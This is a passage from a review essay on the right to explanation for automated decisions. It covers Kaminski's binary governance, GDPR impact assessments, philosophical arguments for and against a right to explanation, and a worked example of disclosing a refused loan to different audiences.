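Instrumental concerns are about consequences, such as errors, bias and discrimination. Kaminski finds that they dominate the debate and lead people to favour tools that work on a whole system, such as audits, oversight boards and technical requirements that apply before anyone uses it. An auditor can compare the results of thousands of applicants, while each applicant sees only her own.

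Dignitary concerns are about respect for the person. One objection, which Kaminski calls largely European, is that letting a machine make decisions about people treats them as objects. Another is that scoring someone means judging them by what other people in the same category have done. Americans are more familiar with the worry about autonomy. A profile can determine which opportunities someone sees, and people who don't know why they are seeing something are easier to manipulate. Kaminski thinks this worry explains much of the anger at Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that targeted American voters before the 2016 election.

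Justificatory concerns are about whether a way of making decisions is legitimate. *Binary Governance* gives the example of a driver who speeds on the way to the hospital. A police officer can decide that the emergency matters even if no rule mentions it, but a machine may not take it into account. Even if an auditor could confirm that a speed camera is accurate for every car, the driver would still have nobody to explain the emergency to.

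The driver needs to know that a decision has been made, learn the reasons for it and have a chance to answer them. American lawyers call these protections due process. Kaminski argues that only individual rights can fully address dignitary and justificatory concerns, so she would combine due process rights with regulation of the whole system. She calls this combination binary governance.

The concerns and the remedies don't match perfectly. If being judged by a machine is itself disrespectful, an explanation won't remove the insult, and the person would need a human decision. Rules for whole systems can also make decisions more legitimate, for instance by keeping lenders from using people's browsing histories. But it is hard to see how any rule written in advance could anticipate everything a person might need to say about her own case.

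### Sharing the work with companies

To oversee whole systems, Kaminski favours collaborative governance, in which public and private bodies share the work of making and enforcing rules. This is a middle ground between a regulator dictating every detail and an industry policing itself. The regulator draws on companies' knowledge, tries to win their support and aims to change how they make decisions internally, but remains responsible for the public interest. The appeal for scoring models is fairly clear, because companies know their own models best and can change them faster than a legislature can change a law.

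Much of the GDPR works this way. It requires companies to assess and reduce serious risks, but doesn't specify what makes a scoring model acceptable. Industry codes of conduct, certification and the authorities' guidelines are supposed to fill in the details.

A company that helps decide what a vague duty means has an interest in an interpretation that is cheap to comply with. Kaminski argues that collaborative governance will fail unless outsiders can hold both the company and the regulator to account. These outsiders include the people the software is used to judge, civil society groups, independent experts and the press.

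In Kaminski's view, the GDPR falls short here because it is mostly designed around cooperation between regulators and companies and leaves everyone else out, which threatens both the quality of the rules and their legitimacy. She thinks an impact assessment should be a three-way conversation between companies, regulators, and affected people or groups representing them. Under the GDPR, companies largely use it internally or, at most, discuss it with a regulator. She suggests that the relative weakness of civil society in the EU may be part of the reason.

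Individual rights in the GDPR therefore also help the public oversee whole systems. A person who asks why a company refused her may learn little that helps her, but a journalist or campaign group can collect many such answers and work out how the system treats people in general. Publicity may then drive away customers or embarrass the company into changing. Kaminski also thinks the public may respond better to one person's account of discrimination than to an agency's statistics. Campaigners might also use freedom of information laws to make some impact assessments and draft codes of conduct public.

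This partly answers Edwards and Veale's transparency fallacy. An explanation that does nothing for the person who receives it might still help someone else expose a bad system. Kaminski admits that linking individual disclosures will be slow and expensive and require a lot of coordination. She leaves open whether the disclosures will be good enough. They may not be, because a company that cherry-picks its counterfactuals could keep the same damaging fact out of every answer, and a journalist who collected a thousand answers might never find it.

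Kaminski also expects individual rights and system-wide oversight to conflict at times. For example, a company might admit a weakness in its model to a regulator in confidence, but hide it if the admission could reach the lawyer of a customer it had turned down. Legislators who want both candour from companies and useful evidence for individuals may have to accept less of each.

### Deciding what disclosure is for

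Kaminski (2019), in *The Right to Explanation, Explained*, complains that the argument over whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation has obscured the much larger system of accountability around it. She thinks the right exists, but treats it and the other individual rights as one half of that system, and impact assessments and inspections as the other half. She reads the GDPR together with the regulators' guidelines and recognises Pasquale's qualified transparency in the result, because individuals get one kind of information while experts and regulators get another.

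Kaminski's chapter *Understanding Transparency in Algorithmic Accountability* (2020) responds to critics of disclosure. They argue that releasing data can do harm, that source code is no use to most people, and that individual explanations distract from better ways to govern. They also argue that companies will use trade secrecy to withhold anything useful. Kaminski is impatient with this combination. If explanations disappoint because companies withhold the important parts, legislators could narrow the exceptions for secrecy instead of giving up on explanations.

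The chapter's main advice is to settle why disclosure is needed before deciding who should see what, when, and how. The answers differ for each of Kaminski's three concerns. A regulator looking for bias needs the data and results of many people, preferably before the system has done much harm. Someone refused a loan needs the reasons for her own result while she can still contest it. The public should also be able to discuss whether lenders should use postcodes at all, and for that people need to know the rule and the lender's reasons for it, but not the source code.

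The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithmic Transparency Backfires* (2026) similarly distinguishes "audit transparency", which gives regulators access to a system's design, training data and outcomes, from "operational transparency", which is disclosure to the people the system evaluates. Laws often treat these very different arrangements as the same.

Gillis and Simons (2019), in *Explanation < Justification*, also start from the purpose of disclosure, but they expect much less of the individual. They define accountability as a relationship in which one party must justify its conduct to another, who can punish it if the justification is inadequate. A king who governs well for fear of rebellion is not accountable in this sense, because he owes his subjects no reasons. A bank that tells a refused customer which inputs lowered her score isn't very accountable either. She learns what the rule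 did but not why the bank adopted it, and she can hardly punish the bank.

Gillis and Simons therefore want companies to justify their goals and design choices to regulators with the information, money and powers to act. This would address Kaminski's instrumental concerns and some of her justificatory ones, but the speeding driver would still have no one to talk to. Gillis and Simons also admit that regulators are not necessarily democratic, and that the GDPR has no satisfactory account of how the public is to oversee its provisions. That is close to Kaminski's own complaint, and it counts against leaving the matter to regulators.

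### How an impact assessment can produce explanations

Individual rights and systemic regulation can support each other only if information passes between them. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments under the GDPR*, Kaminski and Malgieri (2019) propose using the impact assessment for this. Companies already have to carry one out for most of the systems that matter here, and Kaminski and Malgieri ask them to use it deliberately to produce "multi-layered explanations".

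In an Article 35 assessment, the company must describe the processing and its purposes, consider whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, identify the risks to people's rights, and set out how it will reduce them. To do this properly for a scoring model, the company has to write down what the model predicts, which data it uses and whom it might harm. The company needs the same facts to explain the model to anyone else.

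*Multi layered Explanations from Algorithmic Impact Assessments in the GDPR*, a conference version of the proposal, lists the layers:

- general information about the algorithm
- explanations of how it affects groups of people
- a legal justification of individual decisions

An employer that uses software to reject job applications might explain in the general layer that the software predicts which applicants will stay for two years and that engineers trained it on past employees' records. It might also state how often the software is wrong. The employer can write all this before anyone applies, and much of it could go into the notices that Articles 13 and 14 require.

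The group layer would compare how the software treats different kinds of applicant. These could include the people Edwards and Veale worried about, who apply from a public library on an old web browser. An employer that checked for such differences during its assessment could find that the software rejects these applicants unusually often, and then correct or explain the problem.

The individual layer gives people more than a list of inputs. A rejected applicant might learn from a counterfactual that she would have got an interview if she had used a newer browser. A legal justification would require the employer to explain why it is allowed to reject her on that basis, which would be difficult here. She could then challenge the reason itself as well as check the facts.

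The layers depend on each other. An applicant can better understand her own result if she knows what the software is for and how it treats people like her, and the employer can learn from her challenge. Kaminski and Malgieri describe explanation as circular rather than a single fixed statement. Article 35 supports this to some extent because a company must review its assessment when the risks change. If several applicants complain about the browser, the employer should look at the group again, correct the software and rewrite the general description.

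Kaminski and Malgieri also see the assessment as one of the "suitable safeguards" that Article 22 requires for automated decisions. If the assessment also protects the people subject to those decisions, a company that treats it as paperwork for the regulator and does it badly fails those people as well as the regulator.

### Where the proposal is weak

Kaminski and Malgieri acknowledge that impact assessments have shortcomings. The GDPR does not require companies to publish them, although the regulators' guidelines recommend it. If a company does not publish its assessment, outsiders cannot tell whether the explanation an applicant receives matches it. A supervisory authority could check, but only if it asks for the document.

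Outsiders also have little say in what the assessment covers. Under Article 35, a company must seek the views of the people affected, or their representatives, only "where appropriate", and it can protect its commercial interests when it does. An employer is unlikely to test how its software treats library users unless someone suggests it. A librarian or a charity for unemployed people might think of it at once, but the employer decides whether to ask them.

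The company therefore largely regulates itself, with limited oversight from an authority. Kaminski and Malgieri call for a model algorithmic impact assessment and offer suggestions for one. A standard form would at least make it harder for companies to leave out awkward details and would let an authority compare companies' answers, though it would not make companies publish them.

Since then they have concentrated on outside participation. Kaminski and Malgieri (2025), in *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, trace a growing number of laws and proposals that give affected groups a part in decisions about data and AI. They find that racial justice campaigners and corporate risk managers both now favour participation, though the campaigners may want the power to refuse a system, while the managers want to reduce the risks of using it. Laws written under both influences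 tend to be vague. For example, a November 2024 draft of California's rules said that a company's risk assessment "may involve external parties", so a company could comply without involving any.

Kaminski and Malgieri want firmer duties, and serious efforts to give these groups the information and expertise they need. Beyond consultation, they would also recognise several forms of a group right to contest AI systems. A successful challenge would have to significantly affect how a company designs its system, or even whether it keeps using it. This would suit the library users, who each have little chance of success alone. However, someone would have to decide who speaks for a group whose members don't know they belong to it.

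In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), Kaminski and Jennifer Urban, a law professor at Berkeley, had already proposed that the United States adopt an individual right to contest automated decisions, modelled on due process, in addition to regulating systems as a whole. They compared ways of designing it, from detailed rules to broad standards, and from rights that guarantee only a procedure to rights that also define which decisions are wrong. The choice affects how useful an explanation is, because a company that is only required to hear a complaint can do so without changing anything.

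European scholars have continued to connect individual rights to oversight of whole systems since the SCHUFA judgment. Mike (2026), a law scholar at Corvinus University in Budapest, concludes that explainable AI is legally necessary for people to contest decisions under Article 22. He also thinks it is insufficient without genuine human oversight, impact assessments and the EU's newer rules on AI.

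### What is wrong with not knowing?

Kaminski's case for individual rights relies on claims about dignity and legitimacy, which are harder to test than claims about error rates. Several philosophers have tried to explain more precisely why it is wrong to keep people uninformed about automated decisions that affect them.

Vredenburgh (2021) begins *The Right to Explanation* with Josef K. in Franz Kafka's novel *The Trial*, whom officials arrest, try and execute without ever telling him the charge. She compares him to schoolteachers in Washington, D.C. In 2009 the city introduced a complex, proprietary model to identify poor teachers, and officials used its results to help decide whom to dismiss. Teachers could find nobody to explain the dismissals. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how officials could justify judging people by a measure they could not explain.

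Vredenburgh argues that Josef K. and the teachers have lost what she calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to look after their own interests within an institution. People need to be able to influence the rules, plan their lives to satisfy them, and get mistakes corrected. This matters most in institutions such as courts, employers and lenders, which have power over people who can't realistically avoid them. Someone who can't find out the rules can do these things only by guessing.

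For Vredenburgh, an interest like this becomes a right only if it is important and under threat, the right protects it better than the alternatives do, and the burden is tolerable. She considers whether evidence of unfairness would be a less burdensome alternative. In 2012 and 2013 Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled jobs for which he was qualified. Every application involved a personality test, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder. Although he had no explanation, the friend's hint was apparently enough for his father to file a discrimination complaint with the federal agency that handles such cases.

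But Behm's father was a retired lawyer, and Vredenburgh points out that most people in Behm's position would not have known what to do with the hint. Someone who learns that an employer rejected her over her credit score may not realise that the employer used it to judge her trustworthiness, or that it is probably a poor measure of it. To object, she needs to know why the employer used the score.

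Vredenburgh wants decision-makers to state their rules in general terms and give the main reasons for them. She also wants people to learn what usually leads to the results the rules reward. A counterfactual might tell a borrower that closing one credit card would have raised her score enough. Vredenburgh would instead tell her what generally makes people more likely to repay, and which of those things the lender looks at. She thinks this also discourages people from gaming the system, because they will improve the thing that matters and not just the lender's measure of it.

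### Who will help people use an explanation?

Under Vredenburgh's right to an explanation, a simple explanation may leave out what someone needs to challenge a decision, while an accurate one may be too complicated for them to use. Tailoring explanations to each person would avoid this problem but would be very expensive.

Vredenburgh replies that a general rule is often enough. An Australian government system known as Robodebt sent people notices that they owed money for overpaid benefits. It spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year, so it wrongly assumed that seasonal workers earned money in months when they had no work. Once campaigners had publicised this method, people could correct their debts without a detailed account of how the system had handled their own cases.

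Vredenburgh would give people free expert help where the rule isn't enough. When Indiana automated welfare decisions, applicants received notices saying they had failed to cooperate. A state senator complained that applicants could once call a caseworker to find out which document or signature was missing, but now had nobody to ask. Such a caseworker deals with many people, so she may notice when the same mistake keeps happening.

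These experts would fill a gap in Kaminski's scheme, which depends on somebody collecting individual explanations and recognising a pattern. Kaminski relies on journalists and campaigners, who may have neither the time nor the money to do this. Publicly funded experts would see the pattern in their normal work. They would be expensive, but Vredenburgh argues that the cost is tolerable because most of what they need to know is how the institution works, and they can use that knowledge again for the next person. She doesn't estimate the cost.

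Some systems may be too complex for even an expert to summarise accurately. Vredenburgh would rule out opaque high-stakes decisions that impose a harm or deny someone an entitlement if people have no chance to understand how to satisfy the rules. She would accept vaguer explanations for decisions that hand out benefits, provided everyone competing for them understands the rules equally well. She treats credit as an entitlement, as American law effectively does by requiring reasons for every refusal.

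### Explanations for citizens

Vredenburgh gives the right to the person the decision affects. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, thinks explanations are owed mainly to the political community. He begins by defining power as the ability to shape other people's lives when they can't do the same in return. He argues that even someone who uses power well must also use it in the right way and have the right to use it, and that people must be able to tell whether both conditions hold.

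Lazar imagines a town that picks 1,000 residents at random to enforce its litter laws, notifies them privately and keeps no record. The next day one of them orders you to pick up rubbish you didn't drop. She was chosen, but neither of you can show it. He thinks the town has tried and failed to give her authority, because authority depends partly on people being able to recognise it. He concludes that power exercised through secret software has the same defect.

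On Lazar's view, an organisation must be able to explain its system well enough for a reasonably competent citizen to judge whether it follows proper rules, uses appropriate evidence and treats like cases alike. It need not explain every decision to the person concerned. If even a general explanation would help people cheat, as with search rankings, the organisation can explain itself to the public's representatives in a secure setting, much as an army does. Lazar's argument about democracy therefore leads to something like Pasquale's reading room.

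People often object that accuracy matters more than explanation, since most patients would choose a drug that works over one that doctors understand. Lazar replies that medicine is a special case, because researchers can test a drug in controlled trials and a doctor usually wants what the patient wants. A lender, by contrast, can see whether the people it accepts repay, but not whether the people it refused would have, and it may profit from borrowers who struggle.

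Lazar's argument is weaker when the decision-maker is a private company. He thinks companies must meet much the same standards as public bodies when they govern on the community's behalf, as online platforms do when they enforce copyright law. Companies with ordinary market power must still be able to show that they are authorised to use it, but the procedural standards may not apply to them. A phone operator that turns down a customer is probably in this second group. Kaminski's dignitary concerns would still apply to that customer, so they support an individual right in some cases that Lazar's argument may not cover.

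### Can a machine have reasons?

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, doubts that automated systems can supply what these arguments call for. She proposes that we can at least partly explain an event by finding something that made a difference to it, and that a good explanation must also suit the asker's purpose. A mortgage applicant who is refused may learn that her lack of long-term loan history made the difference, and that may be all she needs if she only wants to improve her next application.

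To know whether the decision was fair, she has to ask why loan history counted. A loan history might show that someone uses credit responsibly, or it might just be more common among the wealthy. The second reason would be much harder to defend, although the same fact made the difference in both cases. Taylor argues that answering questions about fairness often requires knowing the reason behind a decision, and that it may make no sense to ask a machine for one. She compares it to asking a cloud why it rained on you.

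She adds that even the facts that made a difference may be impossible to extract from some complex systems. A serious right to an explanation would also require companies to reveal far more about their decisions than anyone ever asked of bank managers. Taylor therefore recommends judging automated systems by their outcomes. If a system consistently favours the rich or produces racist results, that is reason enough to act, even without knowing why.

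The obvious reply is to ask the people who run the system. Perhaps nobody at the bank told the model to count loan history, but someone decided to include it in the data, chose the model's goal and kept using the results. The bank can explain why it thinks those choices are acceptable. The legal justification in Kaminski and Malgieri's individual layer is this kind of reason, given by the company rather than the software.

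Taylor anticipates part of this reply. She allows that a system may reflect its owner's reasons, but observes that companies usually keep those secret too. She is right about this, but a law could change it, and she accepts that people could reasonably ask a company for its reasons if it became more open. The difficulty remains when a model finds a pattern that nobody at the company can explain. The company could then say only that the pattern predicts well, and a regulator or court would have to decide whether that is good enough.

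Information about outcomes also can't serve every purpose that explanations serve. It suits Kaminski's instrumental concerns very well, because discrimination shows up in results across many people. But a mortgage applicant can't learn from a table of approval rates whether the bank has her loan history right or what she should do next. Taylor acknowledges that she hasn't shown how such information would protect people's autonomy.

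*Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) argues that results are not all that matters, and that organisations should avoid uses of AI in which software largely makes the decision and people only check its output. People could still use opaque software in other roles, even for high-risk decisions, as long as they can explain the decision themselves. This would answer Taylor's worry about machines without reasons, but companies would lose much of the speed and savings that lead them to automate decisions.

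### Is self-advocacy enough?

Cordasco and Véliz, writing in the *Journal of Business Ethics* in 2026, challenge Vredenburgh's argument more directly. They accept that people have an interest in understanding and answering decisions about them. An explanation serves that interest only if it is true and someone can check it. Cordasco and Véliz argue that both requirements conflict with accuracy when nobody can state the criteria for a good decision in advance and the decision-maker has to discover them.

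Choosing someone to lead a new research team might be such a case. An experienced manager may recognise the right person without being able to say exactly how. If she must give a full explanation that others can verify, she may rely on qualifications and years of service instead, and make a worse choice. Cordasco and Véliz find a similar trade-off in AI systems. They conclude that a general duty to give full explanations would systematically make decisions worse, so the interest in self-advocacy can't justify such a duty by itself.

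Vredenburgh has a partial answer, because she never asks for a full account of each decision. The manager could state the general rules and her reasons for them while still using judgment. Vredenburgh also lets the duty vary with the stakes. Cordasco and Véliz's concern applies less to credit than to leadership, since a lender usually knows in advance that it wants borrowers who repay, although the model may still find unexpected ways to predict who will. But if the general rules describe the manager's judgment badly, they will also be a poor basis for challenging it, and Cordasco and Véliz's objection still applies.

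Karlan and Kugelberg go further in *No right to an explanation*. They deny that people have such a right in most cases, whether to reasons for a particular bureaucratic decision or to a more general account. *Explanation and agency* defends the "symmetry thesis" that people have no special reason to demand an explanation just because a machine made the decision. Vredenburgh would agree with that much, since Josef K.'s judges were human. The thesis is more of a problem for Kaminski's claim that machine decisions are disrespectful in themselves. It also makes Article 22 harder to defend, which gives someone fewer rights if an official reads her file for a minute before refusing her.

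Cordasco and Véliz's argument is a weaker objection to Kaminski than to Vredenburgh, because Kaminski doesn't rely on a single interest. Cordasco and Véliz themselves think that organisations sometimes owe a full explanation on grounds of legality, fairness or trust. Kim and Routledge, in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, base the right entirely on trust, which matters because people hand over their data before they know everything a company will do with it. Fairness is among Kaminski's instrumental concerns, and legality is close to her justificatory ones if it means that people need reasons to check whether a decision was lawful. If it means only that a statute already requires an explanation, it is a reason for a company to comply but not for a legislator to pass the statute.

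## What would each audience learn about one refused loan?

Whether a lender owes its customers an explanation out of respect, fairness or trust, someone has to decide what the explanation should include. In his 2025 book, Pasquale works through this question using an imaginary applicant called Alice (not the Alice whom Hinns and colleagues imagined). He describes everything the lender did, so readers can compare each possible explanation with the facts. A real applicant can almost never do this.

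### How the lender refused her

The lender had 500 data points on each of 100,000 past borrowers, including the websites they visited and their arrest records. It wanted the same 500 for Alice but found only 450, so it filled in the other 50 using data on past borrowers who lived within ten miles of her.

The lender also "cleaned" Alice's data by removing entries that looked like mistakes. Her file showed 50 visits to the *New York Times* website in one day. No past borrower had visited it more than 20 times in a day, so a data scientist had programmed the software to delete any count above 40, assuming that a browser had kept reloading the page. Deleting Alice's count gave the models a false picture of what she did online.

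Five models then compared her with the past borrowers. Four predicted she would repay on time and one predicted she would default. Under its internal guidance, the lender could not lend to anyone if even one model classed them as likely to default, so it refused her.

Each of these steps probably looked sensible to the person who chose it, but the house rule is harsher than it sounds. Suppose each model wrongly predicts default for 5 percent of good borrowers. If their errors were independent, about 23 percent of good borrowers would get at least one wrong prediction. Models trained on the same records share many errors, so the real figure would probably be lower, though still above 5 percent. The lender also didn't need to delete the newspaper visits entirely. It could have reduced the count to 20, the most it had seen before, and kept some sign that Alice read the news.

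### Four levels of disclosure

Pasquale imagines Alice asking what data the lender used and how. He sketches four possible answers, each including everything in the one before.

| Level | What the lender tells her about the data | What it tells her about their use | What she can now notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | It consulted many public and private records | It used machine learning | Very little |
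| II | The types of record: websites, playlists, food purchases, voting and arrests | Five models processed her file, and the lender attributed some data points to her | The use of arrest records, and a hint that some of "her" data may not be hers |
| III | A full list of the websites, playlists, purchases and public records | The attributed data came from people living near her, one model of the five predicted default, and the guidance forbids a loan in that case | How the lender filled the gaps, and the house rule |
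| IV | The sources of the data, and how the lender cleaned them | Likely reasons for the bad prediction: too many "unserious" websites and too few "serious" ones, too much highly processed food, and no vote in the last three elections | The deleted newspaper visits |

Alice could already object to lending based on arrest records at Level II, without knowing how a model used them. Police in the United States have long concentrated on minority neighbourhoods, so arrest records are a dubious basis for lending. Pasquale gives the similar example of a landlord who consults records of people's foot problems.

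At Level III she learns that the lender judged her partly by her neighbours. Pasquale compares this to redlining, the old practice of refusing loans or offering worse terms to people from certain areas, often because of their race.

She needs both halves of Level IV to find the third fault. The list of websites at Level III might well include the *New York Times*, so she would wrongly conclude that the models had taken it into account. At Level IV she learns that the lender deleted those visits and that too few visits to "serious" websites counted against her. If the lender classes the newspaper as serious, she can ask the lender to restore them. But she won't know whether this would change the result unless someone runs the model again.

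Even at Level IV, Alice may not be able to tell whether the processed food was hers or her neighbours', because the lender never lists the 50 entries it filled in. Pasquale does not mention this problem.

Pasquale calls the levels illustrative, but businesses and campaigners have argued over similar ones. When California's privacy regulator asked in 2021 what companies should have to disclose, Rocket Mortgage, a lender, favoured a notice listing the types of data its models used, which is roughly the part of Level II that covers data. It said that tracking and personalising information about the logic would be too burdensome. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a campaign group, wanted companies to give the principal reasons, the specific data and an explanation of how the system reached its result. Pasquale thinks this could go beyond Level IV, because the lender might also have to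 explain how the most unusual parts of Alice's file affected the outcome.

### Would any level satisfy the Court of Justice?

*Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment in CK's case, summarises the test as whether the company gave a concise and intelligible account of which personal data it used and how. Levels I and II would fail this test, because Alice would learn at most what types of data the lender had and almost nothing about how it used them.

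Level III, by contrast, would tell Alice too much. The two facts she needs most are that one model in five predicted default and that the lender refuses everyone in that position. She would receive them along with hundreds of website addresses and every item of food in the lender's records. Level IV would make the answer even longer.

A better letter would take a little from each level. The lender could explain the single bad prediction and the house rule in a few sentences, list the 50 facts it took from Alice's neighbours, and admit that it deleted her newspaper visits. It could also run the fifth model again with the visits restored and tell her whether the prediction changed, which is the kind of statement the Court suggested. An account of all three faults would fit on two pages. The full list of her data could go in a separate file, since she has a right to it and may want to check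 it for errors.

More depth is not always better for Alice. A lender might prefer to send everything at Level IV, because she is less likely to complain about a deletion if she has to find it on page 30. But an auditor may need the lists that would hide Alice's answer, which is a good reason to separate audiences as well as depths.

If the lender were in the EU, it could not easily escape these duties by having an employee approve the refusal. According to *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), the EU's consumer credit directive requires a clear explanation of any credit assessment that involves any automated processing.

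### What Alice needs to contest the refusal

A short, clear explanation can still leave someone with nothing to dispute. In *On the Possibility of Normative Contestation of Automated Data-Driven Decisions*, Bayamlıoğlu (2018) asks what a person must know to contest a decision. He lists the input data, the norms the system applied, the context and further implications of the decision, and the people or organisations accountable for it.

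Bayamlıoğlu looks for norms in both the inferences a system draws and the decisions that follow from them. In Alice's case, one norm is that people who don't vote are worse risks, and another is that one bad prediction outweighs four good ones. She might accept the first but dispute the second. She learns only the second at Level III, and something about both at Level IV. The lender doesn't say at any level who set the cutoff of 40 visits or who approved the house rule, so she wouldn't know whom to ask to change them. It also doesn't say whether other lenders will hear about the refusal.

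In *The right to contest automated decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation*, Bayamlıoğlu (2022) treats the right to contest as the key to how much transparency the GDPR requires. The Court of Justice reasoned similarly three years later. Bayamlıoğlu considers administrative, procedural and technical measures, and ends with four options for regulators that combine a first and a second layer of transparency. A letter to Alice would therefore not have to provide all the transparency by itself.

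She should also be careful with the reasons at Level IV. *CredWise* (2026), a proposed system for assessing credit risk, treats SHAP results as evidence about the model, not as claims about what causes borrowers' behavior. If Alice voted in the next election, the fifth model might rate her more highly, but she would be no more likely to repay. She could fairly object, because the lender has found only that non-voters were more common among people who defaulted or paid late.

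### Explanations inside the lender

Other people besides Alice lack information. In *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools*, Strandburg (2019) observes that organisations usually divide decisions among people who set the goals, people who turn those goals into criteria, and people who apply the criteria to each case. They have to explain things to one another to coordinate their work and hold each other to account. Strandburg writes mainly about American government agencies, but she thinks many private organisations work the same way.

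At Alice's lender, the directors might set the goal of avoiding defaults. Data scientists and risk managers would turn that goal into 500 data points, five models and a house rule, and a loan officer or a program would apply them. The public also sets some of the goals, for instance through laws against discrimination.

Poor communication between these people could explain the refusal even if no one was careless. The data scientist who chose the cutoff may not have known that a model would treat reading the news as a good sign. The managers who wrote the house rule may not have known how often the models worked from guessed or deleted data. Strandburg warns that this gets worse when an organisation buys its software from a contractor and signs a confidentiality agreement, because its staff may be unable to find out how the software was built.

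A loan officer would also need an explanation if the lender wanted her to overrule a bad prediction. In Strandburg's comparison, officials can apply a fixed blood alcohol limit without understanding the reasons for it, but a judge cannot sensibly depart from a recommended sentence without knowing the basis for it. An officer who sees only the word "default" can't tell whether the model left out something important about Alice.

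Strandburg also points out that an organisation using an opaque model can still explain what it wants to judge, what outcome it measures as a stand-in for it, which inputs it uses, and how staff should combine the prediction with other information. It can also record where its training data came from and how it tested the model.

All three faults in Alice's case are in the part the lender can explain. The lender could describe the filled-in data, the deleted visits and the house rule without interpreting any of the five models. Only the reasons at Level IV require interpreting the models, so their complexity would be a poor excuse for stopping at Level II.

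Other mistakes can stay hidden inside a model. Strandburg describes a project to predict which pneumonia patients were at high risk. Hospitals had routinely sent patients with asthma to intensive care, where they did well, so asthma looked like a sign of low risk in the data. The project's experts noticed this only when they examined a simpler, readable model. They could not find out what other dangerous patterns the opaque model had learned. A lender could make a similar mistake about a group of borrowers, and nobody would find it by reading descriptions of the inputs.

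### Who else needs to know?

Pasquale's four levels all concern what the lender tells Alice. He discusses unions, journalists and campaigners elsewhere in the book, but the following extension of her case to other audiences is not his.

| Audience | Question | Information needed | What they can do with it | What they should not receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Why did the lender refuse me, and was it right? | A short account of the three faults, with her own file available separately | Correct the file, contest the refusal or apply again | Other borrowers' records |
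| Her adviser or union | Does this happen to other people we represent? | The files of people who agree to share them, and the lender's general rules | Spot a repeated fault and complain for several people at once | The files of people who have not agreed |
| An auditor | Do the rules and models work, and for whom do they fail? | The models, code, training data and results, in a secure setting | Rerun cases, measure errors and report them | Names and addresses, where coded records are enough |
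| The supervisory authority | Does the lender break data protection law across its files? | Whatever it needs to investigate, including anything withheld from Alice | Order changes, impose fines and decide how much Alice may see | Copies of files it has no reason to examine |
| A court | Was this refusal lawful, and is any claimed secret genuine? | The disputed evidence, and similar cases for comparison | Order disclosure or a remedy | Secrets that have no bearing on the dispute |
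| The public | Should lenders judge people this way? | The types of data, the lender's goals, the main rules, and error rates for different groups | Criticise the lender, avoid it or campaign for a new law | Anyone's personal file, and exact cutoffs that would help people cheat |

An adviser with thirty refused clients from the same district could notice a pattern that Alice couldn't. The *XAI Clinic Abstract* (2022) from HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet, makes a similar point about community advocates, who are more interested in a model as a whole, including its limits, than in one result. Uber drivers, for example, wanted to know how often the higher fares that drew them to an area led to higher earnings, which one driver's records would not have shown.

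Advisers can do a lot without seeing any code. Strandburg thinks advocacy groups with some expertise could judge whether an organisation has chosen a biased measure of success, used an unacceptable input or left out an important one. They would need data scientists' help to assess the training data and test results. Small groups could pool their money to pay for this, but might still struggle to keep up with the number of systems in use.

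The auditor could put the newspaper visits back into Alice's file and rerun the fifth model, then do the same for everyone affected by the cutoff. To test the house rule, she could set aside some of the 80,000 borrowers who repaid on time, have the lender retrain the models without them, and count how many of them the rule would have refused. She would need the actual records for this. Strandburg would make summaries of training data available but normally keep the data itself confidential to protect people's privacy, so an auditor would have to work under stricter conditions than a campaign group.

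A supervisory authority should look beyond overall averages. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026), which discusses digital lending in several African countries, argues that testing for overall disparities between groups is necessary but not sufficient, and recommends that supervisors also demand a breakdown of how the system routes applicants. It adds that an audit should flag disparities even when the model does not directly cause them, although the right response may then be different. In Alice's case, the authority could ask how often the lender fills in missing data for people from each area. If the lender has better records for rich districts than for poorer ones, it would guess more often about people in the poorer districts, even if each model treated identical files identically.

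The authority and the court depend on the lender having kept its records. Pasquale warns that a company could program its systems to delete the data behind a decision soon afterwards, then say that disclosure is impossible. Deletion can protect people's privacy, so a regulator can't simply ban it. One compromise would be to make the lender keep the file at least until the deadline for challenging the refusal has passed.

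A court would usually need less information than the authority, because it decides only one dispute. But if Alice claimed that the lender had discriminated against people from her area, her own file would not be enough, and the judge might also need other applicants' results.

Cheating is the hardest problem when the audience is the public. If the lender announced that it rewarded visits to serious news sites and deleted counts above 40, anyone could set a browser to load the *New York Times* 40 times a day. The lender could reasonably keep that number secret for a while, though a rule that people can defeat so easily may not be worth having. The rules also won't stay secret if the lender explains its decision to every refused applicant. Alice could post her letter online, and a campaign group with a few hundred such letters could work out many of the rules.

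### Three ways to divide disclosure

Pasquale's four levels all have the same reader and vary only in depth. They help a legislator decide how much a lender must tell an applicant, because they show what a weak duty would leave out. But none of them includes other applicants' results, so Alice could get everything at Level IV without learning whether the lender refuses people from her area unusually often.

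In *The Black Box Society*, Pasquale had also varied the audience and timing of disclosure. Under that scheme, an auditor could check the cutoff before the lender used it, and Alice would get her letter while she could still contest the refusal. The public could learn the exact number once the lender had replaced it. The scheme settles who gets information and when, but not what it should be about, so the lender could still send Alice a list of data when she needed a justification.

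Kaminski and Malgieri instead start with what the company has to explain. Under the general and group layers of *Multi layered Explanations from Algorithmic Impact Assessments in the GDPR*, Alice's lender would describe the five models and compare applicants whose missing data it had filled in with everyone else. This comparison could reveal redlining that Alice would not see at any of Pasquale's four levels. In the individual layer, the lender would have to defend refusing her because of one prediction out of five. At Pasquale's Level IV, the lender tells her which facts probably led to that prediction, but not why it thinks it may judge borrowers by whether they vote.

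These layers don't determine who sees what, so the lender could put the comparison of groups in an impact assessment that nobody outside the company reads and still claim to have explained it.

The three approaches work better together. A regulator could first choose what the lender must explain, then decide who needs to know and when, and then set how much detail each reader gets. If it chose the filled-in data, Alice would get a list of the 50 entries with her refusal. An auditor would get the refusal rates for each area and the code that produced the entries, ideally before the lender used the system. The public might need only one sentence saying that the lender fills gaps in people's files with data about their neighbours.

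## Which newer laws give different information to different audiences?

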